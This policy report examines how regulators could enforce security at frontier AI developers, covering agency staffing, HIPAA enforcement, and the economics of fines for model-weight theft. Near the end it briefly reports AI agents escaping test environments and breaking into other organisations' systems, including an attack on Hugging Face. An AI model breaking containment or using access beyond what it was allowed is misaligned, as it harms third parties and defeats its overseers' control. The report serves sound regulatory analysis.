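A regulator that finds a violation needs lawyers to prove it and to defend the penalty on appeal. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the litigation over most of that fine ended in Intel's favour in October 2024. Few regulators can afford many cases of that length. A regulator that can't has a reason to accept a weak settlement, and the company's lawyers will know this when they negotiate.

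Before a case begins, a regulator has to decide which attackers a developer should be able to withstand, and this is hard without access to classified intelligence. RAND's experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an official who sees only public reports may set the standard too low or inspect the wrong company first. Mitch and colleagues list intelligence-sharing among the things that only a government can offer developers. The AI Office has a particular difficulty because intelligence remains a national matter in the EU, and the Commission depends on what member states choose to share.

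### Who has the staff

A Commission official told Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a similar count of 36 people for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the two units combined.

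The Commission hopes to recruit about 40 more contract staff for these units during 2027. These are probably the 38 posts that it mentioned to Tech Policy Press. The EU has yet to agree the budget for them, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. If it fills every post, the two units will have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

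Some of the new staff may know how to protect model weights. The call lists weight security, security auditing and simulated attacks among the desired skills, but only for one of its ten kinds of technology specialist. Contracts are for one year at first and six at most, and only EU citizens could apply. Applications closed in September 2026 for jobs that start in 2027 at the earliest. Transformer reported in 2025 that some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for an answer.

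Pay is also a problem. According to the same article, the AI Office recently advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The office still recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. But in 2025 at least two of its staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute, which can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs.

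The AI Office has also sought outside help with assessing models through a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk, such as loss of control or cyber offence. Contractors on these lots study what a model might do or help someone do, so they could help investigate an escaped agent. But none of the five lots covers whether a thief could copy the weights. To assess that, the AI Office will have to rely mainly on its own staff or sign another contract.

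In the US, the bodies with legal power are separate from the body with technical knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission has legal power, but its chairman told Congress in 2019 that only about 40 of its employees worked full-time on internet privacy and data security. That figure is old and the agency can move people between cases, but those employees had to cover most of the American economy, not just a handful of AI developers.

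The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and has highly regarded researchers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to listen to it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million.

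CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it had no permanent director and no longer published its research. The report put the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The British institute is the best-staffed of these bodies, with about 250 staff in August 2025, but it also has no regulatory powers and can't fine anyone.

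| Body | Staff or budget | What it can do about a developer's security |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on compliance (July 2026) | Request information and evaluate models, with fines imposed by the Commission |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 40 full-time staff on internet privacy and data security (2019) | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
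| US CAISI | $10 million a year (2026) | Test models with the company's agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) | Test models with the company's agreement |
| US health department's Office for Civil Rights | 91 investigators (2023), for more than one million organisations | Nothing about model weights, but it can fine organisations that protect health records poorly |

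State enforcement will depend on how many people each attorney general assigns to it, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets that number. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General brings the cases, so both offices need people who understand the reports. New York's new office may be able to borrow some bank examiners from its department. Illinois will need fewer engineers because it relies on outside auditors, but it will still need someone who can recognise a poor audit.

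### What happens when capacity runs out

The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, has lost investigators while its workload has grown. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the number of investigators fell from 130 in the 2010 financial year to 91 in 2023, after a low of 60 in 2022. Complaints reached a record 51,779 in 2022, or about 860 per investigator, compared with fewer than 90 in 2010.

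These figures come from the office's reply to the inspector general, in which it explained why it needed more money. The complaints also include civil rights cases unrelated to data security. But reports of large data breaches rose steeply too, to 721 in the 2023 financial year. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 for calendar year 2024, 9% fewer than in calendar year 2023.

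The shortage limited what the office checked. Its audits of 2016 and 2017 covered at most 8 of the 180 requirements in its own audit guide, none of them on physical or technical protection. More than 70 organisations had serious problems, but the office opened follow-up reviews of only three. By June 2024 it had begun no further audits, which it blamed on a lack of money.

Lack of money only partly explains weak enforcement. The office had made the audits voluntary and did not require anyone to fix what they found. It argued that the law lets an organisation pay a fine instead of agreeing to a corrective action plan, and that the office had no power to ask a court to order fixes. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that an organisation still has to comply after it pays. In July 2026, it closed its recommendation on correcting deficiencies promptly as unimplemented and its other three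 as implemented. The European Commission could face a similar problem, because the AI Act gives it no simple power to order a specific security improvement. More inspectors would find more weaknesses, but developers might still be slow to fix them.

Approval delays can weaken security as well as slow business. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, struggled to process a growing number of applications, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded to the delays by using services it had not approved. If an AI law required approval before each release and developers waited months for it, politicians would come under pressure to grant exceptions. A regulator can avoid this by inspecting developers on a fixed schedule that doesn't hold up releases.

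Enforcement staff also need legal authority. The agency that ran the American chemical-security programme lost its authority when the law lapsed in July 2023, and a federal statute could end New York's and California's authority just as they finish training their staff.

### Does the small number of developers help?

By one estimate, between 5 and 15 companies worldwide are above the EU's threshold for the most capable models. The AI Office has 38 safety staff, or between 2.5 and 7.6 per company. Even the lower figure is about 28,000 times the ratio in American health privacy. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that the office should focus its limited resources on these few developers and not wait for a major incident.

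The comparison makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is, because a frontier developer is far harder to examine than a dentist's practice, and the same staff have other work. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also oversees AI systems that companies build on their own models, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It also has to check copyright and training data at many more companies. Within AI safety, staff have to cover biological attacks, manipulation and other risks besides weak security.

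Suppose 10 of the 38 safety staff had the right skills and worked only on developers' security, for 200 days a year each. Together they would have 2,000 working days a year. An examination by four people over five months, about the scale of an AAL-2 audit, takes around 400 working days, so the ten could examine roughly five developers a year. If there were fifteen developers, each would be examined only once every three years, and its systems might change greatly between examinations.

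Examining all fifteen every year would take 30 people. That is fewer than the number of posts the Commission hopes to fill in 2027, although it wants those people for many other tasks. The headcount therefore supports the argument that close supervision is affordable fairly well, and paying 30 specialists would take up a tiny share of a national budget. It would be much harder to find 30 who can test a frontier developer's security and would rather work for a regulator than for a developer.

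The number of companies to supervise may also grow, because cheaper chips will bring more developers over the EU's threshold unless the Commission raises it. Supervision would remain affordable for a while, but the regulator would have to choose more carefully where to send its staff.

### How regulators choose where to look

Most regulators rely partly on reports from outside the agency to choose what to investigate. HIPAA investigators respond to complaints and breach reports, and also conduct some random audits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to report events and performance figures, then directs more inspections to those with repeated or serious problems. The AI Office can use similar information. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the office's new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and the panel of 60 independent experts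 that supports it.

Regulators also sort companies by how much harm they could do. The American chemical rules applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous substances, and the AI Act's strictest duties apply only above its computation threshold. This works well when size is a good guide to danger, but less well for security, where a smaller developer with a capable model may be the easier target.

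Complaints and incident reports miss thefts that nobody notices, and they can also direct attention to the wrong companies. OpenAI and Anthropic deserved the Commission's November questions about the incidents they had reported, but a developer with poor monitoring might have had similar failures without detecting them. If only companies that report incidents face hard questions, their rivals will learn to monitor less closely.

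Random checks correct for this, since a company can't avoid them by staying quiet. But they have a drawback, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who also ran the trial of pollution auditors there, describe the experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the state's environmental regulator, which roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants and had to assign the extra visits at random.

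The plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly more often with the pollution rules, and their average emissions did not clearly fall. The researchers think this was mainly because the regulator was already sending inspectors to the plants it suspected most. Some of these could expect ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the targeted ones, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so a plant moderately over the limit had little to fear from a second visit.

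The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The regulator also had poor information, and in the model, better monitoring reduced pollution further.

The Gujarat trial suggests that regulators of AI developers shouldn't measure enforcement by the number of visits. Inspecting a data centre will change little if the developer expects no consequence for a moderate weakness. But the case for letting officials choose which sites to inspect is weaker for AI, because a very dirty plant gives off smoke and a smell, whereas a developer with weak security can look just like one with strong security. There are also so few developers that a regulator can examine each of them in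 turn and use its judgement to decide what to test there. For example, it could test the backup system first if other developers have neglected theirs. It could also pick a few other systems at random so that the developer's staff can't predict which ones it will test.

### Ways to get more money and expertise

The regulated companies could pay for enforcement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, and New York's financial regulator charges banks and insurers for supervising them. The EU collects a yearly fee from the largest online platforms and search engines under its Digital Services Act, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no equivalent for general-purpose models. If 15 developers split the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind equally, each would pay about $6.7 million. That is 1.3% of revenue for a company at California's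 threshold of $500 million and a far smaller share for the largest companies, so a fee proportional to revenue would be fairer than a flat one.

A regulator funded by so few companies could come to depend on them. If five companies paid equal shares, each would provide 20% of the budget, more than some rules for auditors treat as safe. The danger is much smaller if the law fixes the fee and a company can't reduce it by complaining or threatening to leave. The legislature also has to draft the fee carefully. Meta and TikTok challenged the Digital Services Act fee, and an EU court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission had set out the method for calculating it in the wrong kind of legal act.

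Fees don't solve the hiring problem unless the regulator can pay more than normal public salaries. A cheaper option is to bring people in temporarily. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. People from AI companies would bring recent knowledge of how developers store their weights, but they might go easy on a former or future employer. The AI Office's six-year limit on contracts adds to this risk, because its specialists will have to look for other jobs, and many of the best-paid ones are at the companies they supervised.

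A regulator can also lose good people because of their ties to industry. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Specialists on loan from national cybersecurity agencies would avoid most of these conflicts. Many of them have security clearance and experience with state attackers, so they would ease two shortages. They may know less about training clusters, but a good security engineer can learn about them in months.

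Regulators can also share outside evaluators. SecureBio (2026), a group that assesses biological risks, won a contract from CAISI and then joined a consortium working for the AI Office, so the two authorities did not each have to find and train a separate team. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models. Its members include SaferAI, which also campaigns for the Commission to use its powers. That need not bias the work, but a developer facing a penalty would certainly raise it. There are so few experts that a regulator will rarely find one with no ties to the companies or their critics, so it should publish those ties and have a second team check any finding that could lead to a fine.

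Cooperation between authorities would save the most duplicated work, because the Commission and the Federal Trade Commission have been asking the same two companies about the same incidents. Competition authorities often ask companies to waive confidentiality so that they can compare documents, and AI regulators could do the same. Intelligence is harder to share, but an agency can describe what an attacker can do without revealing how it knows. The American nuclear regulator similarly uses intelligence assessments to define the attackers that power plants must withstand.

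The British institute would be a useful partner for this. It works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and it found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the documents accompanying their models. CAISI is currently less dependable. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's managers to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more money. Until CAISI publishes its results again, a foreign regulator would be unwise to base a case on its conclusions without repeating the tests.

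## Can a fine after an incident deter underinvestment in security?

The fines that current laws allow after a theft give a developer good reason to pay for cheap security measures but little reason to pay for expensive ones. Thefts are rare and often go unnoticed, so a fine has to be very large to change a company's decisions. Economists have modeled this problem since the 1960s, and their models help show how large the fine must be and when raising it stops helping.

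### What makes a fine deter

In his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The essay covers tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery, and its reasoning fits a company that saves money by neglecting security.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of having to pay it. The expected fine is the product of the two. A 1% chance of paying $100 million and a 10% chance of paying $10 million both give an expected fine of $1 million, so a risk-neutral company will treat them as equal.

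Rare, very large fines look attractive because the state can raise a fine without paying for more investigators. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy in Becker's model is to cut the chance of conviction almost to zero and raise the fine to match. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and that statistics on seven serious crimes in the US suggested offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. This evidence may not apply to company boards, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results could easily ignore a fine that will probably arrive, if ever, under a successor.

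In Becker's model, if the state catches every offender, the right fine equals the harm to others plus the cost of catching the offender. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to be about twice as large.

### What a company would spend without a fine

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built the standard model of how much a company should spend on security for its own sake, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. Call the spending z, the chance of a breach at that level of spending S(z), and the company's loss from a breach L. The company chooses z to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

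z + S(z) × L

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company keeps spending on security until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. They found that, under fairly broad assumptions about the relationship between spending and the probability of a breach, the company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect with no spending. Mathematicians later extended this rule to many other forms of that relationship, though Willemson and Hausken found cases where it fails.

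The original model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou, 2015) extends the model to include that harm. The best level of spending for society then depends on the combined losses of the company and outsiders, but the company still responds only to its own losses. The larger the outsiders' share, the further the company's spending falls below the best level for society.

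### An illustrative developer

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. A developer has yearly revenue of $30 billion. It can buy security measures for $500 million a year that would cut the chance of its weights being stolen in a given year from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion.

The package lowers the chance of theft by 4 percentage points. That is worth $80 million a year to the developer (4% of $2 billion) and $2.08 billion a year to society as a whole (4% of $52 billion). The benefit to society far exceeds the package's cost, but the developer would lose $420 million a year by buying it.

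The 37% rule leads to the same conclusion. Without the package, the developer's expected loss is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, so it should spend at most about $37 million on reducing that loss. Society's expected loss is $2.6 billion, which would justify spending up to about $957 million. The conclusion doesn't depend on the rule, because no company acting only for itself would pay $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

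A fine has to close the gap of $420 million a year. Suppose half of all thefts come to light.

- **A fine for every detected theft.** Without the package, the developer has a 2.5% chance of paying the fine each year. With it, the chance is 0.5%. The package therefore saves the developer 2% of the fine, and 2% of the fine reaches $420 million only if the fine is $21 billion.
- **A fine only if the developer's security was deficient.** Without the package, the chance of paying is again 2.5%. With it, the chance is zero, because the developer has done what the law requires. The fine must be $16.8 billion.

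Both are far below the $100 billion fine that would make the developer bear all the expected harm to outsiders ($50 billion, doubled because half of thefts stay hidden). The lower sums are enough here because the package's benefits are so large relative to its cost.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, which for this developer would be $0.9 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. A 2.5% yearly chance of paying that fine adds $22.5 million to the expected yearly cost of neglecting security, leaving a gap of almost $400 million. At the same probability, a single California penalty of $1 million adds $25,000.

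The same $0.9 billion is enough if inspectors find the deficiency in about 47% of years, since 47% of $0.9 billion is roughly $420 million. The regulator could do this by inspecting in two years out of three, with a 70% chance of finding the problem each time. Inspectors can find poor security in any year, whereas a theft comes to light about once in forty years.

This comparison assumes that the regulator would impose the maximum fine on a company whose weaknesses had harmed nobody, which officials might well hesitate to do. If they imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer would expect to pay at most $90 million a year, even if inspectors found the deficiency every time, and it would still save money by neglecting its security. In that case, inspections would have to lead to an enforceable order to fix the problem or a sanction more expensive than a fine. Mitch and colleagues include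 suspension of operations among the sanctions in their strictest model. One month without sales would cost this developer up to $2.5 billion in revenue, though its customers would suffer too.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the rest of the example as it was.

| Assumption | Fine needed for every detected theft | Fine needed if only deficient developers pay | Share of years in which inspections must find the deficiency, with a $0.9 billion fine |
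|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $21 billion | $16.8 billion | 47% |
| All thefts come to light | $10.5 billion | $8.4 billion | 47% |
| One theft in ten comes to light | $105 billion | $84 billion | 47% |
| The package costs $100 million | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | 2% |
| A theft costs the developer $10 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | 11% |
| The package cuts the risk from 20% to 4% | $2.25 billion | $1.8 billion | 20% |
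| The package cuts the risk from 5% to 4% | $96 billion | $19.2 billion | 53% |

The required fine falls below $0.9 billion only if the package is much cheaper and careful developers don't have to pay. If only deficient developers are fined, a developer breaks even when the package costs $102.5 million, which is the $80 million it is worth to the developer anyway plus the $22.5 million expected fine. Existing maximum fines can therefore give a developer a reason to review who has access to its weights, but they are much too low to make rebuilding a data centre around an isolated network worthwhile.

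A developer that stood to lose $12.5 billion or more from a theft would buy the original package without any threat of a fine. Anyone who thinks self-interest already protects model weights is implying that the $2 billion figure is far too low.

The harm to outsiders doesn't affect any of the required fines. It affects only whether the package is worth buying, which it is if outsiders would lose more than $10.5 billion. Nobody knows the real figure, but the decision depends only on whether it exceeds that threshold. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how much harm breaches do to outsiders. That method suits stolen card numbers better than stolen weights, for which the public record consists of one or two leaks.

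Thieves who can't steal from one developer may also turn to another. If half of the thefts that the package prevents happen at other developers instead, society's gain drops to $1.04 billion, which is still twice the package's cost.

### When the company cannot pay

A fine of $21 billion might exceed everything a developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Similarly, a company that can cause more harm than it can pay for might spend too little on safety. An example is an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

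In Shavell's model, the right level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that can't pay for all the harm counts only the part it could pay for, so it takes less care, or none if its assets are small enough.

The problem is less severe if companies have to pay only for accidents caused by carelessness. Proper care then removes the liability altogether, whereas it only lowers the chance of paying if companies are liable for every accident. A company may therefore take proper care even though it could never pay for the full harm. In the example, a developer would need to be able to pay $16.8 billion for a fine for deficient security to make it buy the package, and $21 billion for a fine for every detected theft to do so. A developer that could pay $18 billion would therefore buy the package under a large enough fine for deficient security, but not under a fine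 for every detected theft, however large. One that could pay only $10 billion would not buy it under either rule.

A legal cap on fines weakens deterrence in the same way as a developer's inability to pay. A $0.9 billion cap leads even a rich developer to treat a $50 billion disaster as if it cost $0.9 billion plus the developer's own losses.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating two problems that economists long treated as one: companies that escape detection and companies that can't pay. A bigger fine can make up for undetected thefts, but it doesn't further deter a company that already couldn't pay a smaller one. Where both problems exist, the low chance of detection raises the fine needed for deterrence beyond what the company could pay.

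A developer with a high market value can pay a fine larger than its cash reserves by selling new shares. But the theft that leads to the fine may reduce the value of those shares.

Shavell discusses several remedies, and each has a weakness when applied to AI developers:

- **Compulsory insurance** would make the developer pay for the risk in advance. In the example, a fair premium for the harm to outsiders would be $2.5 billion a year without the package and $0.5 billion with it, so the developer would save $2 billion by spending $500 million. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the package. If it can't, a fully insured company in Shavell's model takes no care at all. The insurer would therefore have to inspect, and it would need enough capital to cover a $50 billion claim.
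- **A minimum level of assets** would keep out companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause. It would also exclude small developers that could easily afford their expected losses, because those are far smaller than the worst case.
- **Liability for parent companies and other owners** brings in more money. It reduces risk only if those owners can control what the developer does, which a minority investor often can't.
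- **Direct regulation of safety** doesn't depend on the company's wealth, but it is only as good as the regulator's ability to write sensible rules.

### Hiding a theft, or not looking for one

The example treated the share of thefts that come to light as fixed, but the developer can influence it. Becker observed that offenders with more to lose from a conviction spend more on planning, lawyers and appeals, and even on bribes. Intel spent about fifteen years contesting a fine of €1.06 billion, so a developer facing a fine of $16.8 billion would have good reason to conceal the theft and, if it were discovered, to contest the fine.

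Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied its weights, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out if it says nothing. Reporting the theft means paying the $0.9 billion fine, while staying silent gives the developer an 80% chance of paying nothing. For silence to cost as much as reporting on average, the law would have to add $3.6 billion for concealment, for a total of $4.5 billion, or five times the cap.

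The law could instead cut the fine by 80% for developers that report promptly. This would not weaken deterrence if a developer that stayed silent would expect to pay only a fifth of the fine anyway. The regulator would also learn about every theft that the developer discovers. Competition authorities similarly reduce fines for cartel members who confess.

Neither approach helps with a developer that doesn't look for thefts. Better monitoring makes a developer more likely to discover a theft, and so more likely to be fined. If monitoring raised the share of thefts discovered from 50% to 90%, a developer without the security package would expect to pay an extra $18 million a year under the $0.9 billion cap, or an extra $336 million under a $16.8 billion fine. A fine large enough to make up for poor detection would therefore give a careless developer a strong reason to keep detection poor. Few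 companies would switch off their logs, since monitoring has other benefits and most security staff want to catch intruders. More plausibly, a finance department might keep postponing the budget for better logs.

A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring good logs and checking them before an incident. It could then fine a developer for missing logs without proving that a theft occurred.

### Attackers who defeat good security

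The package in the example stops four out of five thefts. It might stop far fewer by the intelligence service of a leading state, as in the last row of the table, where the risk falls only from 5% to 4%. The package is still barely worth its cost to society, because it prevents an expected loss of $520 million for $500 million.

Fining the developer for every detected theft works very badly in this case. A developer that buys the package would still pay the fine four-fifths as often as before, so the fine would have to be $96 billion to make the purchase worthwhile. If only deficient developers are fined, the fine needs to be $19.2 billion, because a developer that buys the package would never have to pay it.

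But that lower figure is right only if officials can tell a careless developer from an unlucky one. They will judge after a theft, when the thieves' route looks obvious, and even RAND's experts disagreed about what counts as good security against a state. If officials wrongly blamed half of the developers that had bought the package and lost their weights anyway, the necessary fine would rise from $19.2 billion to $32 billion. An agreed standard, written before the theft, would reduce such mistakes, and a developer could keep an auditor's report as evidence that it met the standard.

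### Harm that a fine cannot undo

A fine can't bring back stolen weights, so it works only as a threat. Becker argued that well-chosen fines can fully compensate victims, but in the example, a $0.9 billion fine would cover less than 2% of the outsiders' losses, even if the victims received all of it.

The regulator would also wait a long time to use its power. A developer without the package would suffer a detected theft about once in forty years, and by then it would have lost its weights twice on average. Other developers would see few fines from which to judge how serious the regulator was. Under inspections, by contrast, a mistake usually leaves a weakness open for another few months, and often nobody will have exploited it.

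Delay weakens the threat further. Suppose the developer would pay the fine five years after the theft, because the thieves stayed hidden or the case went to court. If it could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the necessary fine rises from $16.8 billion to about $27 billion.

It would also be hard to base the fine on the harm done. A thief might keep a model for years before using it, and investigators might never connect a later attack with the stolen copy. The average of $50 billion could combine a large chance of no harm with a small chance of a catastrophe. A fine based on actual harm would then usually be zero, but after a catastrophe it would be too large for the developer to pay. A regulator would do better to fine the developer for deficient security, whatever the thief did afterwards.

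### Customers, investors and executives

The best argument that fines don't have to be so large is that companies fear other losses more. Suppose investors value the illustrative developer at $600 billion, or twenty times its revenue. The $0.9 billion fine leaves a gap of $397.5 million a year. An extra loss of about $20 billion whenever a theft became public, or only 3.3% of the company's value, would close that gap. If investors reacted that strongly, the expected loss in value would provide most of the deterrence.

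Markets may not react that strongly, because a copied model keeps working for its paying customers. The fall in market value would also matter only if it were additional to the $2 billion loss already in the example, which includes lost business. And it can't happen unless the theft becomes public, so the fear of losing $20 billion in market value gives managers a much stronger reason to hide a theft than a $0.9 billion fine does. The possible market reaction therefore supports the case for large penalties for concealment, even if it weakens the case for large fines for the theft itself.

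These calculations treat a company as a single person. Shavell (2005) notes that the parties in his later model of minimum-asset and insurance requirements are individuals, and that many, but not all, of the model's conclusions should carry over to firms. One difference is that the managers who save money on security don't pay the fine themselves. An executive who owns 1% of the company would bear about $9 million of a $900 million fine, and one who owns no shares might lose only a bonus.

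Lawmakers could make executives personally liable. But if a manager earned an extra $2 million by postponing the package for a year, and had a 2.5% chance of being in charge when a theft came to light, deterring them would take a personal fine of $80 million. Most managers couldn't pay that, so Shavell's problem would recur on a smaller scale. Their employers might also reimburse them, unless the law forbade it.

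Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter people when the threat of losing their assets would not. Becker preferred fines where they work, because prisons use up money and people's time while a fine only moves money from one person to another. Prison also seems too harsh for an executive who made an honest mistake about security, and the threat of it would give the person who discovers a theft a strong reason to keep quiet. Personal liability makes more sense for lying to an inspector or ordering staff to hide a theft. Those acts are easier to define than inadequate security, and an executive can avoid them without spending anything.

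### The case for waiting until something happens

The main advantage of penalties after an incident is that they cost little to enforce. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2013) compares regulation with the negligence rule, under which a court examines how careful a company was only after harm has occurred. The negligence rule requires far fewer examinations than regulation does, so each one can be more detailed.

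If fifteen companies like the illustrative developer all neglected their security, officials would have to investigate a theft about once every two years and eight months. Inspectors would need at least seven successful inspections a year, almost nineteen times as many cases, to find the deficiency at each company in 47% of years. With the same total effort, investigators could spend almost nineteen times as long on each theft as inspectors could on each inspection. This argument is weak for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Seven inspections a year is a small number for a public authority, and the saving from investigating only thefts is tiny compared with the expected harm to outsiders of $2.5 billion a year from each careless company.

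Fining a developer for every theft, whatever precautions it took, also lets it choose its own methods. A company knows its systems better than a regulator does and may find a way to get the same protection for $200 million, perhaps one that no official has thought of. The fine gives it a reason to look for one, whereas under a checklist it might have to spend the full $500 million. This advantage shrinks if officials fine only companies with deficient security, because they must then decide what counts as deficient, though they can still accept unusual methods that work.

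After a theft, investigators also know which route the thieves took, so they can examine that part of the system closely. Inspectors working before the theft would have had to guess which weakness mattered. Investigators may also discover a kind of attack that no rule covered. It would be unfair to fine the developer for failing to foresee it, but the regulator could update the standard so that other developers have to guard against it.

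A fine for every theft has the further advantage of covering the harm that remains when a company has done everything right. A developer with the package still imposes an expected loss of $500 million a year on other people (1% of $50 billion), and it pays none of this under an inspection regime or a fine only for deficient security. Shavell notes that companies engage in too much dangerous activity if they only have to follow safety rules. A developer that had to pay for every theft might decide that a model very good at designing weapons was not worth keeping, or delay training the model until it could be better protected. But this requires penalties close to the full harm, which no developer in this example could pay.

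### Theft compared with containment failures

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four conditions that determine whether it is better to make companies pay for harm or to regulate them in advance. Applied to AI developers, these conditions support different answers for stolen weights and escaped agents.

| Condition | Theft of model weights | Containment failures |
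|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer knows its own systems, but intelligence agencies know more about the most capable attackers | Mostly the developer |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | Perhaps not, if others lose tens of billions of dollars | Probably, for incidents as serious as those known from 2026 |
| Might the company escape a claim? | Often, because thieves keep quiet and later misuse is hard to trace | Less often, because the victim can notice the break-in |
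| What does enforcement cost? | Less after the fact, but there are few developers to inspect | Less after the fact, though incidents may be frequent |

The second and third conditions are strong reasons not to rely on penalties after a theft, but much weaker reasons not to rely on them after a containment failure. In a second invented example, better isolation of test environments costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that an agent breaks into someone else's systems from 50% to 10%. Each break-in costs the developer $50 million, so the isolation saves it an expected $20 million a year and leaves it $80 million worse off overall. If every break-in is discovered, a fine of $160 million on developers with deficient isolation offsets that loss. If only half are discovered, the fine must be $320 million. Both fines are well below the $0.9 billion cap.

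This is encouraging, but it depends on the law applying to agents that escape during tests and on somebody finding out whose agents they were. Both were uncertain in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took several days to find out whose agents were involved.

Shavell concludes that direct regulation should significantly constrain companies when the hazards to health or the environment are serious. That fits stolen weights better than most containment failures, although an agent that got into a hospital's or a power company's systems could also pose a serious hazard. A related paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly alone, and that it is generally better to use both. Regulators know too little about each company to set exactly the right rules, and liability gives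 companies too little reason to take care if they may escape a claim or be unable to pay.

*Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models security spending by software companies. In the model, a company that must pay for all the damage spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. A minimum security standard combined with liability for part of the damage can correct both problems. The model assumes that customers can also protect themselves, and that the company can still limit the damage once an attack has begun. A developer whose weights are already on someone else's computer has few ways to limit the damage, so regulators would have to rely more on the minimum standard.

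## What happened when other industries were penalised for security failures?

Regulators in other industries have often imposed fines far below the legal maximum, about two years after a breach came to light. Fines alone left companies to fix their own security, while American settlements often also required years of outside assessments. Some penalties failed in court because the rules behind them were vague or written for another purpose. Researchers studying fines and disclosure laws have found mostly small improvements in security, and nearly all of their work concerns personal data.

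| Case | What went wrong | Time from discovery to penalty | Sum first proposed | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | An intruder used a contractor's login to steal customers' card details | 25 months | £183.4 million | £20 million |
| Marriott | An intruder stayed in a hotel booking system for four years | 25 months | £99.2 million | £18.4 million |
| Capita | Staff took 58 hours to isolate an infected laptop | 30 months | £45 million | £14 million |
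| Equifax | Staff did not fix a known software flaw | 24 months | Not published | $575 million to $700 million, more than half of it for consumers |
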